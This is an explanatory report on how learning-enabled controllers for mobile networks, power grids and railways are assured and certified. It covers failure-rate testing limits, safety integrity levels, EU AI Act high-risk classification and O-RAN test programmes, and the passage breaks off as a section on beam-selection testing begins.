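# Certifying learning-enabled controllers in telecommunications, power and rail networks

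## Learning controllers and what it means to certify them

A learning-enabled controller is control software whose decisions depend on a model fitted to data rather than only on hand-written rules. Engineers are developing such controllers for mobile networks, power grids and railways, where they would take over work that people or fixed formulas do now, such as choosing radio settings, keeping voltages within limits and watching the track ahead of a train. All three industries have established methods for deciding whether control equipment is fit for service. They developed these methods for relays, circuits and hand-written programs, and the methods are harder to apply to fitted models.

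### A controller from each network

An idle mobile phone picks a cell to listen to by comparing signal measurements with parameters the operator has chosen. Illian, Khalili and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cells on Autopilot* that operators mostly set these parameters by hand, from experience, and rarely adapt them to changing conditions. Their system, CellPilot, tunes them by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards those that earned more. In a study with real-world data, CellPilot outperformed conventional heuristic reconfiguration by up to 167%. This figure is a best case for network performance and doesn't measure how badly the agent might behave in unusual conditions.

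The comparable job on a power grid is voltage regulation, which means adjusting transformers, capacitor banks and inverters to keep the voltage at every point near its nominal value as demand and solar output vary. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) lists this among the tasks to which researchers have applied reinforcement learning. It adds that practical deployment remains hard because trial and error must not breach the grid's safety limits, the method needs a great many samples, and the controller has to cope with rare emergencies. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark that researchers designed with power system operators, reaches much the same conclusion about existing methods.

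Rail companies want models that recognise obstacles. Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn's *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations* (2025) describes a research project in which a person remotely drives a train around a depot with support from an AI obstacle detector. Operating a train without that person is much harder. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) examines one component of a planned driverless regional train, a track detector that labels each pixel of a camera image 1 if it shows track and 0 if it does not. Other software needs this output to determine whether an object is in the way.

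### Measure, decide, act

Every controller repeats a loop in which it measures the state of the network, decides what to do, and acts. In the antenna controller of *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning Training over Digital Twin Enabled Multi-fidelity Networks* (2026), a base station resets the tilt of its antennas at fixed intervals to give moving users better data rates, without knowing where they will be by the next reset. Each new tilt changes who gets a good signal, and therefore what the station measures next. A controller's error thus alters the conditions it will face next, unlike an error in a model that only makes forecasts. The track detector is slightly different because it is part of the measurement step, and its mistakes affect the brakes only through other software. Engineers can also break the loop by running a controller in shadow mode, where it receives live data but its decisions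 take no effect.

Approval depends as much on whether a model changes after training as on what it controls. A frozen model keeps the same parameters throughout its service. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report on aircraft systems, calls this a static model and notes that developers may later replace it with another static model fitted to data from service. That replacement is retraining. Online learning changes the parameters while the model is controlling the live system. The NASA report uses "online" more loosely, for any training that takes its examples one after another, so the word's meaning needs checking in each standard that uses it. Some systems mix approaches, such as an antenna controller mentioned in *Site-Specific Cell Shaping* (2026) that combines offline learning across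 many agents with online learning by a single agent.

An assessor can examine a frozen model without time pressure. Periodic retraining produces a series of models, each with its own behaviour. Online learning changes the model in service, so it soon differs from the one the assessor examined.

### The terms of approval

Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system. Certification is narrower. It is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or process meets stated requirements, so a certificate shows only that those requirements were met. Many telecommunications certificates are based on conformance tests, which check whether equipment behaves as a published specification says, usually at its interfaces. A radio unit can pass such a test by formatting every message correctly, even if the model controlling it makes poor choices.

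A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The rail definition is narrower. The 2024 draft of CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), the new edition of the European standard for signalling electronics, described a safety case as a documented demonstration that the product complies with the specified safety requirements. The two definitions are nearly the same for an interlocking, the equipment that stops signallers from setting conflicting routes, because engineers can write down what it must never do, but they differ for a camera model because nobody can fully specify what a person on the track looks like.

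The phrase "given environment" refers to the operating domain, meaning the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work and for which its developers gathered evidence. Drift is a change in operating conditions that makes the training data unrepresentative. Agogino and colleagues call this distribution shift and give the example of weather or a time of day that differs from the conditions during data collection. Drift can occur without any change to the software. One defence is a runtime guard, a separate, conventionally verified mechanism that blocks or replaces the learned model's unsafe actions.

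Rail and industrial engineers also grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, describes an ambiguity in the grade that is important for learned models. Formally, a SIL prescribes how carefully developers must work to avoid design errors. Yet the standards also include tables that give each level a tolerable rate of unsafe failures (between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-9}$ per hour for SIL 4), and users understandably expect the equipment to achieve that rate.

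### Who approves what

In telecommunications, industry bodies publish interface specifications, and manufacturers and test laboratories check equipment against them. The operator then runs its own acceptance tests and decides whether to deploy the equipment. Public regulators license spectrum and limit radio emissions, but no safety authority has traditionally assessed how a controller picks its cell parameters. A bad choice usually causes poor coverage or dropped calls, which affect the operator's own customers first, though emergency calls use the same cells.

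Owners and operators of the North American bulk power system must follow mandatory reliability standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes these standards, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Auditors later check the companies' records for compliance. A utility does not usually submit a new control algorithm for approval before installing it. It installs the algorithm on its own responsibility and must be able to show later that it complied with the standards.

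In European rail, the examination comes first. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), whoever proposes a change to the railway must judge whether the change is significant for safety. If it is, an independent assessment body examines how the proposer managed the risks and what the results were, then delivers a report. This body may belong to the proposer's own organisation if it meets the regulation's tests of competence and independence. CENELEC defines the safety authority as the body that authorises operation.

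The regulation allows the proposer three grounds for calling a risk acceptable: following a recognised code of practice, matching a similar system already proven in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. A new kind of learned detector has few established codes or similar systems to draw on, so its proposer will tend to need the explicit estimate, for which the regulation sets numerical targets. If a technical function's failure could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, the proposer does not have to reduce the risk further after showing that the failure rate is at or below $10^{-9}$ per operating hour. For accidents that affect very few people and kill at least one, the figure is $10^{-7}$. Because these targets concern failures that lead directly to an accident, a proposer may work to a less demanding target by showing that a barrier outside the system gives the same level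 of safety. This is a strong reason to put a runtime guard around a learned model.

### How far testing can go

The obvious way to demonstrate a failure rate is to run the system and count. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper from 1993, set out the arithmetic. Suppose that each input has a small, constant probability $p$ of triggering a failure, and that the software receives $K$ inputs an hour. The probability of getting through $n$ hours without a failure is then

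$$(1-p)^{Kn} \approx e^{-\lambda n}, \qquad \lambda = Kp,$$

where $\lambda$ is the failure rate per hour. Now suppose the system has in fact run for $n$ hours without failing. Some values of $\lambda$ are so high that a clean run of that length would have had less than a 5% chance of happening, and a tester can reject those with 95% confidence. The boundary lies where

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

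For 99% confidence the numerator becomes $\ln 100$, or 4.61. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) therefore gives 4.61 million as the number of passed tests needed to claim a failure probability of one in a million.

Take a target of one dangerous failure in $10^8$ hours, the lenient end of SIL 4. The tester needs about $3 \times 10^8$ hours with no failure. A thousand trains running day and night accumulate 8.76 million hours a year, so they would need some 34 years. One dangerous failure along the way raises the requirement to about $4.7 \times 10^8$ hours, or 54 years. The same calculation for the other grades, again taking the lenient end of each band, gives:

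| Grade | Tolerable unsafe failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed (95% confidence) | Time for 1,000 units running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | $3 \times 10^5$ | 12 to 13 days |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | $3 \times 10^6$ | 4 months |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | $3 \times 10^7$ | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | $3 \times 10^8$ | 34 years |

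IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, recommends statistical testing, as *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) notes. Such testing is useful for the lower grades, where a large fleet could finish within months. But testing to the Commission's target of $10^{-9}$ would take the same thousand trains more than 340 years.

Decades of ordinary service might supply the hours instead. For SIL 4 signalling equipment, Short added up the running time of on-board train-control units and four families of interlocking and found $7.1 \times 10^8$ hours with no known accident caused by an unsafe failure. Short cautiously assumed one accident, which gives a rate of $1.4 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour. (Dividing one by the hours corresponds to only about 63% confidence; the $3/n$ bound would be $4.2 \times 10^{-9}$.) But a SIL concerns unsafe failures,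 most of which hurt nobody. In British records, about one in 500 cases of a train passing a stop signal in potentially dangerous circumstances led to an accident. If the ratio is similar for signalling failures, the record can only support an unsafe failure rate between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$, which is the SIL 2 range. Short conjectured that fuller data on installed equipment would bring the figure to the edge of SIL 4. The total also pools several products over three decades, and no single version of any product has run for nearly that many hours.

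Strictly, the count applies only to the version tested, so it restarts from zero whenever the program is corrected. Software engineers have tried to get around this with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as people find and remove bugs. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an experimental program and found that it would take about 340,000 years of testing just to discover the last bug that had to be removed to reach their reliability target. For learned models, even the extrapolation is doubtful. Retraining can change every parameter at once, so a new version may fix one error and introduce another, and the failure rate may not fall steadily.

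The bound also assumes that test inputs occur in the same proportions as inputs in service. Drift in the service inputs breaks that assumption even when the software is unchanged. Deliberate searches for failures also violate it. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) explains that a counterexample proves that failure is possible but does not show how often it happens, and that an unsuccessful search does not establish a failure rate either.

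Controllers that make decisions infrequently can be tested in less time. In Butler and Finelli's calculations, a program that handles ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing to meet their target, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over ten hours. If the program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, it needs only 1.3 years. An antenna controller that changes settings once a day is somewhat similar, and a simulator could run it through decades of decisions quickly. The resulting claim would then depend on how closely the simulator resembles the real network. A train's camera model has to process a stream of images while the train moves, so its testing can't be shortened in this way.

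### Why code-based assurance does not fit a learned model

Conventional safety software can reach SIL 4 without a 34-year wait because most of the confidence in it comes from how people built it. Short explains that the European rail standards count only random failures towards the numerical target and rely on prescribed development processes to address design errors. The Commission's regulation likewise requires processes "commensurate with" the target. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, interpret this practice in terms of probability. Good development raises the probability that a program contains no faults, and a program without faults will never fail. An assessor who is, say, 99% sure that a program has no faults can therefore be at least 99% sure that it will run without failure. Evidence from earlier failure-free running is then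 needed only for the remaining 1%, the possibility that the program does contain faults.

This argument seems unlikely to help with a camera model. Its developers have measured its error rate, so they know that it misclassifies some images. The probability that it is free of faults is therefore close to zero, and assurance depends mainly on observed behaviour, where the $3/n$ arithmetic applies.

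Development processes are also less effective for learned controllers. In conventional software, an engineer can trace the rule "brake if an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance" to a few lines of code, a colleague can review those lines, and a tester can try distances on either side of the threshold. Coverage tools report any branch of the program that no test has executed, which points to a missing test or to code that doesn't implement any requirement.

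Developers convey a requirement such as "recognise a person on the track in the rain" to a neural network mainly by choosing and labelling images, which training turns into a large set of numerical weights. No particular weight implements the rain part of the requirement, and Agogino and colleagues therefore conclude that, for functions such as perception, engineers cannot readily trace the general requirement down to the data that encode the detailed behaviour. Review is also less useful, because a colleague can read the weights but will learn little from them. High code coverage becomes almost trivial to achieve, since a handful of images can exercise nearly every line of the code that runs the network while testing very little of what it has learned. The usual methods still work on that code, which is ordinary software, but they do not check the learned behaviour that matters.

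Evidence about data and performance replaces them. The University of York's guidance *Verification of the learned model* includes checks on whether the test data sufficiently cover the operating scenarios and whether developers kept them separate from the training data. It also allows static analysis of the model, with the warning that learned models can be hard to analyse because they are hard to explain. Agogino and colleagues add two properties for developers to demonstrate. A model should generalise, performing as required on unseen inputs from its operating domain, and it should be robust, keeping its intended behaviour under bounded disturbances to an input.

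Both properties rest on performance metrics, which Agogino and colleagues caution do not readily relate to safety objectives. The usual metric is the average error over a test set, which can hide a run of related errors, such as a detector missing one person in dark clothing in every frame until the train arrives. Agogino and colleagues also leave open how much evidence would be enough for a given level of risk. They restrict their recommendations to static networks that learn from labelled examples, which suits a track detector but excludes reinforcement learning, the method used in CellPilot and much of the research on voltage control.

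## The EU AI Act: which network controllers count as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires some of this evidence about data and performance, but only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The duties fall mainly on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The network operator that uses the system is the deployer, and an operator that builds its own controller is both provider and deployer.

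### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 sets out two routes by which an AI system counts as high-risk, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces it in a marked-up copy of the current Act. The first route applies when the system is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The second applies to the uses listed in Annex III. That list does not include railways, but point 2 covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

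For a controller inside a larger system, both routes depend on the term "safety component", which means a part that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, explains that this wording was too unclear and could make too many systems high-risk. It specifies that a part fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, service efficiency and automation. Under Article 6(1b), however, such a system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

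The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) uses a gas boiler to distinguish an AI system's purpose from the effects of its failure. A system that tunes combustion to save fuel has no safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if the boiler's design means that a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. A system that learns when the household wants heating is not a safety component, because its mistakes lead only to discomfort or higher bills.

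A base station with a learned antenna controller probably does not qualify as high-risk through Annex I, even though the annex includes the EU law on radio equipment. The European Commission notes that manufacturers of radio equipment may assess its safety themselves, without a notified body (an outside assessor designated by a member state) and without having to follow harmonised standards. Problems with radio spectrum or interference can still make an outside assessment necessary, but under the new Article 6(1c), an assessment required solely for such reasons does not count towards high-risk status unless health and safety are also affected.

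### Where rail falls

Rail comes under the Act through the product route. Section B of Annex I lists the rail interoperability directive, (EU) 2016/797, which governs the technical compatibility and authorisation of trains and railway equipment across the EU. The European Commission's examples of safety components include an onboard AI system that monitors speed limits and prevents collisions and derailments. An obstacle detector for a driverless train would very likely qualify too.

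The high-risk label has little direct effect on Section B products. Under Article 2(2), the only provisions that apply generally to high-risk systems in these products are the classification rule itself, a new Article 60a on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws or deal with transition and review. The evidence requirements in Articles 8 to 15 therefore do not bind the provider of a train's detector. The European Parliament and Council expect sectoral laws to adopt corresponding requirements "in due course". For machinery, which they moved into Section B in July 2026, the Commission has to write matching requirements into machinery law, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

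Until rail law changes, the railway's own procedures, including those of Regulation 402/2013, therefore determine what evidence is enough, and rail law governs what happens after retraining. Article 60a newly allows a member state to let companies test such systems in real conditions to see whether they meet Articles 8 to 15, if the state first adopts a framework for the tests and notifies the Commission. A rail company could use these tests to gather evidence of whether its system meets requirements that do not yet bind it.

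### The Commission's examples for networks

Annex III is the important list for power and telecommunications. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) summarises the draft guidelines on it, under which a high-risk system must meet three conditions. It must be intended as a safety component, its use must concern one of the listed infrastructures, and its deployer must be a "critical entity" that a member state has designated under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same software can therefore be high-risk at one utility and not at another. A deployer does not have to tell its suppliers about its designation, but it can ask for high-risk compliance in its procurement documents.

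The Commission also interprets "safety component" narrowly here, requiring a system to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. This wording comes from the Act's preamble, where *Recital 55* (reprinted by Mishcon de Reya) describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, "but which are not necessary in order for the system to function". A fire alarm in a data centre fits this description because the centre can process data without it, but people may die if the alarm fails during a fire.

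The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of its AI Act Service Desk, applies the test to particular systems:

| Infrastructure | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Network optimisation, load prediction, management of trouble tickets |
| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Traffic analysis that does not directly change how traffic is managed |
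| Electricity | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Demand forecasting, warnings of possible outages, anomaly detection for later improvements |

On this basis CellPilot, which tunes how idle phones choose a cell, would not be high-risk, because it optimises a network. Demand forecasting is excluded because other equipment handles the grid's core safety functions, so a bad forecast does not disable them.

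Traffic lights are in scope because the controller directly affects whether vehicles collide. The Commission also includes a more elaborate traffic controller that communicates with road users and can give some of them priority. It describes smoother traffic flow as a key advantage of this system, which suggests optimisation, but adds that a malfunction could cause accidents, gridlock or delays to ambulances. The Commission therefore considers the effects of an optimiser's failure on roads, but in its telecommunications examples it considers mainly the optimiser's purpose.

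### Two anomaly detectors

Two of the electricity examples are difficult to tell apart. A system is high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as load distribution or shutdown procedures. It is not high-risk if it detects or predicts incidents and warns the control centre, where an operator may then switch loads to prevent an outage. A system that only finds anomalies for an operator to check is also not high-risk.

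Suppose a model detects unusual readings from a transformer and an engineer responds by moving load elsewhere. The model can accurately be described both as supporting a decision about load distribution and as giving a warning that allowed an operator to switch loads. A person makes the final decision under either description, so human involvement does not distinguish them.

The European Commission excludes the warning tool partly because it is one precaution among several and the grid can operate safely without it. This distinction could work if operators depend on the high-risk detector and have no equivalent backup, though the Commission doesn't state this in its example. The Commission also argues that a mistaken warning causes no outage, but this argument is weaker because missing a real fault is the more dangerous mistake for a detector. The Commission's own draft on regulated products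 lists false negatives among the failures that can make a system a safety component.

The examples are also inconsistent about whether it matters that a network can run without the system. The Commission includes a detector of heavy objects on weak bridges and notes that bridge managers do not need it for normal operation, comparing it to an emergency button. But it excludes a traffic analysis tool partly because traffic systems can function without it. One way to reconcile most of the examples is to define a safety component as something unnecessary for ordinary operation but essential for safe operation, like the fire alarm. The Commission does not state the test in this form.

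Whether a product counts as high-risk may depend heavily on how its provider describes it. The Act defines intended purpose by the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Two companies could sell nearly identical anomaly detectors, one for "shutdown support" and the other for "operator awareness", and reach different conclusions about their duties. The failure test is supposed to prevent this because it depends on the consequences of failure, but the Commission gives the test much less weight in the electricity examples than in the boiler example.

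None of the electricity examples adjusts the grid itself, so it is unclear whether a learned voltage regulator counts as high-risk. Its provider could cite the demand forecasting example and argue that separate protection equipment handles safety. An objector could cite the traffic lights, where software also acts directly on a network and mistakes can hurt people. Excessive voltage can damage customers' equipment, and the Act's definition includes danger to property. The provider's argument would be much stronger if a runtime guard reliably disconnected equipment or restored conventional control before the voltage became dangerous. Such a guard might keep the learned part outside the high-risk category as well as making it safer.

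### Is the narrow reading right?

The legislators' stated aim supports a narrow reading. The European Parliament and Council wanted the category to include only systems that could harm people or property, and they were worried about the cost of compliance. Grid operators use many forecasts and warnings, and conventional protection works independently of most of them. If the full set of duties applied to every additional warning tool, a utility might reasonably install fewer of them, which would not make the grid safer.

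The main objection is that outages harm people too. A patient using a ventilator at home needs electricity, and someone having a heart attack needs a phone network that can connect an emergency call. Recital 55 gives large-scale danger to life and disruption of social and economic activity as the reason for regulating infrastructure. The European Commission nevertheless excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances, for example over 15-minute intervals, from the high-risk category. It acknowledges that the system's errors can affect grid stability and the electricity supply, but considers the link to potential harm too indirect.

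The Act's definition of a serious incident partly supports the objection, because it lists serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure separately from death or injury. But the reporting procedures are part of the quality management that the Act requires from providers of high-risk systems, so they do not apply to the provider of an excluded optimiser, even if it contributes to a regional blackout.

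The narrow reading is convincing for ticket management and for forecasts that a person or an independent safeguard checks before they affect the network, but less so for software that changes live settings without such protection. Legislators added Article 6(1b) after the Commission had published its draft, and its wording covers any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the system's purpose. This gives the objectors a stronger textual argument than they had in May 2026. They would still have to show a real danger in the particular network, because the Commission does not accept a purely theoretical possibility of failure.

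### What a high-risk provider must show

Articles 9 to 15 list the evidence. The right-hand column below applies them to a hypothetical grid anomaly detector.

| Article | What the provider must show | A possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | It has identified and reduced foreseeable risks, and the remaining risk is acceptable | A limit on missed faults, chosen before testing |
| 10, data | The data are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors | Measurements from the region where the detector will work, including rare faults |
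| 11, documentation | A technical file demonstrates compliance before the system goes on sale and stays up to date | Test results linked to a particular version of the model |
| 12, records | The system automatically logs relevant events throughout its life | The time of each alarm and the readings that caused it |
| 13, instructions | Deployers know the system's accuracy, its limits and any changes planned in advance | A warning about lower accuracy during storms |
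| 14, human oversight | People can understand, override and stop the system | Training for operators on when to distrust an alarm |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Performance is adequate and consistent, even with faults or attacks | Tests with broken sensors and falsified readings |

These requirements address several weaknesses of code-based assurance. Article 10 covers the data that determine a model's behaviour and requires providers to consider the geographical and functional setting where the system will operate. A detector trained only on a dense urban grid would therefore need further evidence before a rural utility could rely on it.

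The Act does not set an acceptable failure rate. Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, and the provider chooses them. Rail has a target of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour for the most serious accidents, but providers of grid detectors have no equivalent number to meet. Two providers could therefore comply with very different thresholds.

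Some requirements are awkward for a controller that acts continuously. Article 14 calls for a stop button or similar means of halting the system in a safe state. A utility can't pause its grid while it investigates a strange voltage setting, so stopping a learned regulator safely means handing control to something else. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans, which could include this handover.

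The Act also permits online learning. Under Article 15, providers of systems that continue to learn in service must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. This risk is part of the feedback problem with an antenna controller. The Article gives no method for measuring the risk and no threshold for when it is small enough.

### Who checks the evidence

For critical infrastructure systems in Annex III, the provider checks its own compliance, a procedure called internal control. No outside body has to examine the model, the data or the test results. Within Annex III, the outside assessors, called notified bodies, currently assess only biometric systems. The provider signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark to declare that the system complies with EU rules.

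Under this procedure, the provider declares its own compliance rather than obtaining certification. A national market surveillance authority can later ask the provider to demonstrate compliance, so the arrangement is closer to the North American grid rules than to European rail approval. The authority might not examine a grid detector until after something has gone wrong.

A network optimiser that is not a safety component is not listed in Annex III, so its provider seems to have no duty under Article 6 to record why it considers the system to be outside the list. Providers of listed systems can argue under Article 6(3) that their system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, but they must then record their reasoning and register the system. McCann FitzGerald expects this exception to be of little use for infrastructure, since a system that directly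 protects a network does more than a minor task.

### Missing standards and later dates

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these general requirements into technical ones. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed both that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management (Article 17), while the others were still in development. Providers therefore still lack harmonised standards for the main technical evidence in Articles 9 to 15.

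The delay is one reason legislators postponed the duties. Those for Annex III systems, originally due on 2 August 2026, will apply from 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk systems under Annex I will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. This postponement has little practical effect on rail while Article 2(2) leaves the requirements to sectoral law. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

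The guidelines are late as well. The Act required the European Commission to provide them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only drafts, on 19 May, and consulted on them until 23 June. It does not appear to have adopted a final version, and its Service Desk page on infrastructure still refers readers to the "draft Guidelines". The drafts need at least one update, because their list of provisions that apply to rail predates Article 60a.

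The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) would not settle the difficult cases even in final form. Their general part states that the guidance is not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission also intends the guidelines to help market surveillance authorities assess whether a system is high-risk, so a provider that departs from them would probably need a good explanation.

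If a provider has lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, the European Parliament and Council also allow it to keep supplying the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems that public authorities use are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030, according to McCann FitzGerald. A private utility that installs an anomaly detector in November 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without the evidence that the Act would require for a new design introduced a month later.

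## Open RAN and 3GPP: what telecom certificates test

The AI Act leaves most learned controllers in mobile networks outside its high-risk class, so the evidence for them comes mainly from the industry's own specifications and tests. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) and the O-RAN ALLIANCE write the most important ones. 3GPP standardises cellular technology, including the radio link between a phone and a base station. The O-RAN ALLIANCE, which five mobile operators formed in 2018, adds specifications for Open RAN. The radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that connects phones by radio, and Open RAN lets an operator assemble it from different suppliers' products.

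### Two controllers and their apps

In a conventional base station, the control algorithms are part of the supplier's software. An operator can set targets for them but can't replace them. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (I, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the O-RAN ALLIANCE wanted operators to choose the algorithms as well. Its specifications therefore define separate hosts, called RAN intelligent controllers (RICs), for control applications.

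The network has two of these controllers because its decisions differ in speed. The non-real-time RIC works on timescales of a second or more. Its applications, called rApps, use measurements from many cells to train models and set policies. The near-real-time RIC works on timescales from 10 milliseconds to one second, and its applications, called xApps, respond to recent measurements. The base station makes the fastest decisions, such as which phone transmits in the next time slot. Researchers have proposed a third kind of app that would run there.

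Three interfaces connect the apps to the network. An rApp uses R1 to reach its controller's services, including model management. A1 carries policies from the slower controller to the faster one, the near-real-time RIC. E2 carries measurements from the radio equipment to the near-real-time RIC and control requests back to the equipment.

Chih-Lin I and colleagues show how these fit together with an energy-saving example. An rApp registers a trained model through R1 and uses it to work out how far a large antenna array can shrink while still providing good service. The non-real-time RIC sends these limits over A1. An xApp checks current conditions, picks an antenna configuration within the limits and requests it over E2. The base station's distributed unit, which handles scheduling and much of the signal processing, passes the change to the radio unit at the antenna. Measurements of energy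 use and service quality later help update the model.

The A1 limits constrain the xApp somewhat as a runtime guard would. But in this example a learned model in the rApp sets them, so a bad prediction could let the xApp switch off too much of the antenna.

### What the certificates cover

The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *O-RAN Testing* (2025), a white paper by 15 organisations, sorts the Alliance's test specifications into four families. Three correspond to long-standing awards, and the fourth, security, gained its own certificate in 2026.

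| Test family | What the test checks | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | One product follows the specification at its interfaces | Certificate for that product |
| Interoperability | Two products work together across an interface | Badge for both products |
| End-to-end | A phone can communicate through the complete system | Badge for every product in the system |
| Security | Protective functions work, including under emulated attacks | Security certificate for radio units |

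Only laboratories approved by the O-RAN ALLIANCE, called Open Testing and Integration Centres, can issue its certificates and badges. The Alliance's *O-RAN Certification and Badging Program* describes the aim as testing once and deploying many times. Rakuten Symphony (2026) announced in January that it had completed the set of one certificate and two badges.

Conformance tests can't guarantee that two products will work together, because each interface has so many possible configurations. The interoperability tests address this by testing a pair of products as one system. Neither kind of test checks whether a control decision was sensible, so a badly judged request from an xApp passes if its E2 message is correctly formatted.

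End-to-end tests come closer to evaluating a controller's decisions because they measure the service users receive. They include special load tests for emergency calls and for earthquake and tsunami warnings, so they could detect a controller that blocked emergency calls under the tested load. However, the result applies to the whole system in one configuration. According to the O-RAN ALLIANCE paper, when capacity falls short, it may be hard to tell which component or configuration file is responsible. The latest end-to-end specification, listed in the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026), still treats the system as a black box.

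The awards have also focused on radio equipment. According to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *Overview of Open Testing and Integration Centre (OTIC)* (2023), the rules allowed a certificate for a near-real-time RIC, but the Alliance had defined awards only for radio units, distributed and central units, and complete base stations, with none for xApps or rApps. The Alliance had published conformance tests for A1, R1 and E2 by the end of 2024, and its programme's stated scope now includes use-case testing. But the new certificate in July 2026 covered the security of radio units, not the behaviour of apps.

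The O-RAN ALLIANCE warns operators that a certificate or badge does not replace their own tests before deployment. Operators that belong to the Alliance can ask the laboratory for the full test report, which is more informative than either.

### Why there is no general pass mark

Tang, Shah and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *AI Testing Framework for Next-G O-RAN Networks* that the O-RAN specifications described where and how to train AI models but not how to test the controllers that used them. The O-RAN Alliance has since published tests for the controllers' interfaces, but testing the quality of their decisions remains a problem.

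The 2025 white paper concludes that it is impossible to define a broadly applicable test with clear criteria for passing and failing, because the Alliance's use cases, such as saving energy or steering traffic between cells, have no minimum performance requirements, and different developers' apps may work on different principles. The contributors wrote in their own names rather than the Alliance's. Several of them sell test equipment or run laboratories and would profit from such a test, which makes their conclusion more convincing.

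A common pass mark for energy-saving apps is hard to set because networks serve different purposes. A radio unit can reduce power when it has nothing to send, but waking up again may delay users' data. Suppose one app saves 20% of the energy and adds five milliseconds of delay, while another saves 12% and adds none. A rural operator may prefer the first app, but a factory with wireless robots may reject it because of the delay.

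An rApp's function can be tested once an operator has specified what it should do. An rApp from AirHop Communications received a Silver badge from the Telecom Infra Project, an industry organisation, after a test based on requirements from Deutsche Telekom. The app assigned physical cell identifiers, the numbers by which phones tell nearby cells apart. A laboratory in Berlin ran it on another company's controller with a simulated network. Cell identifiers are unusually easy to test because networks reuse a limited set of numbers, and a tester can check whether neighbouring cells have received the same one. There is no equally simple check for the best balance between energy and delay.

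In February 2026, there were still no general methods for validating and testing AI in telecommunications. NTIA's *AI RAN for 6G* (2026), a US government summary of an industry meeting, reports that the UK's SONIC Labs believes standards bodies need to develop frameworks for this.

### Testing a beam-selection model step by step

Alavirad, Raghothaman and colleagues (2024) show what a closer examination of a model could involve. In the research report *Principles and Methodologies for AI/ML Testing in Next Generation Networks*, they tested a publicly available neural network that selects radio beams. They work for Dell and the test equipment makers Keysight and VIAVI, and the report presents their views rather than the Alliance's.

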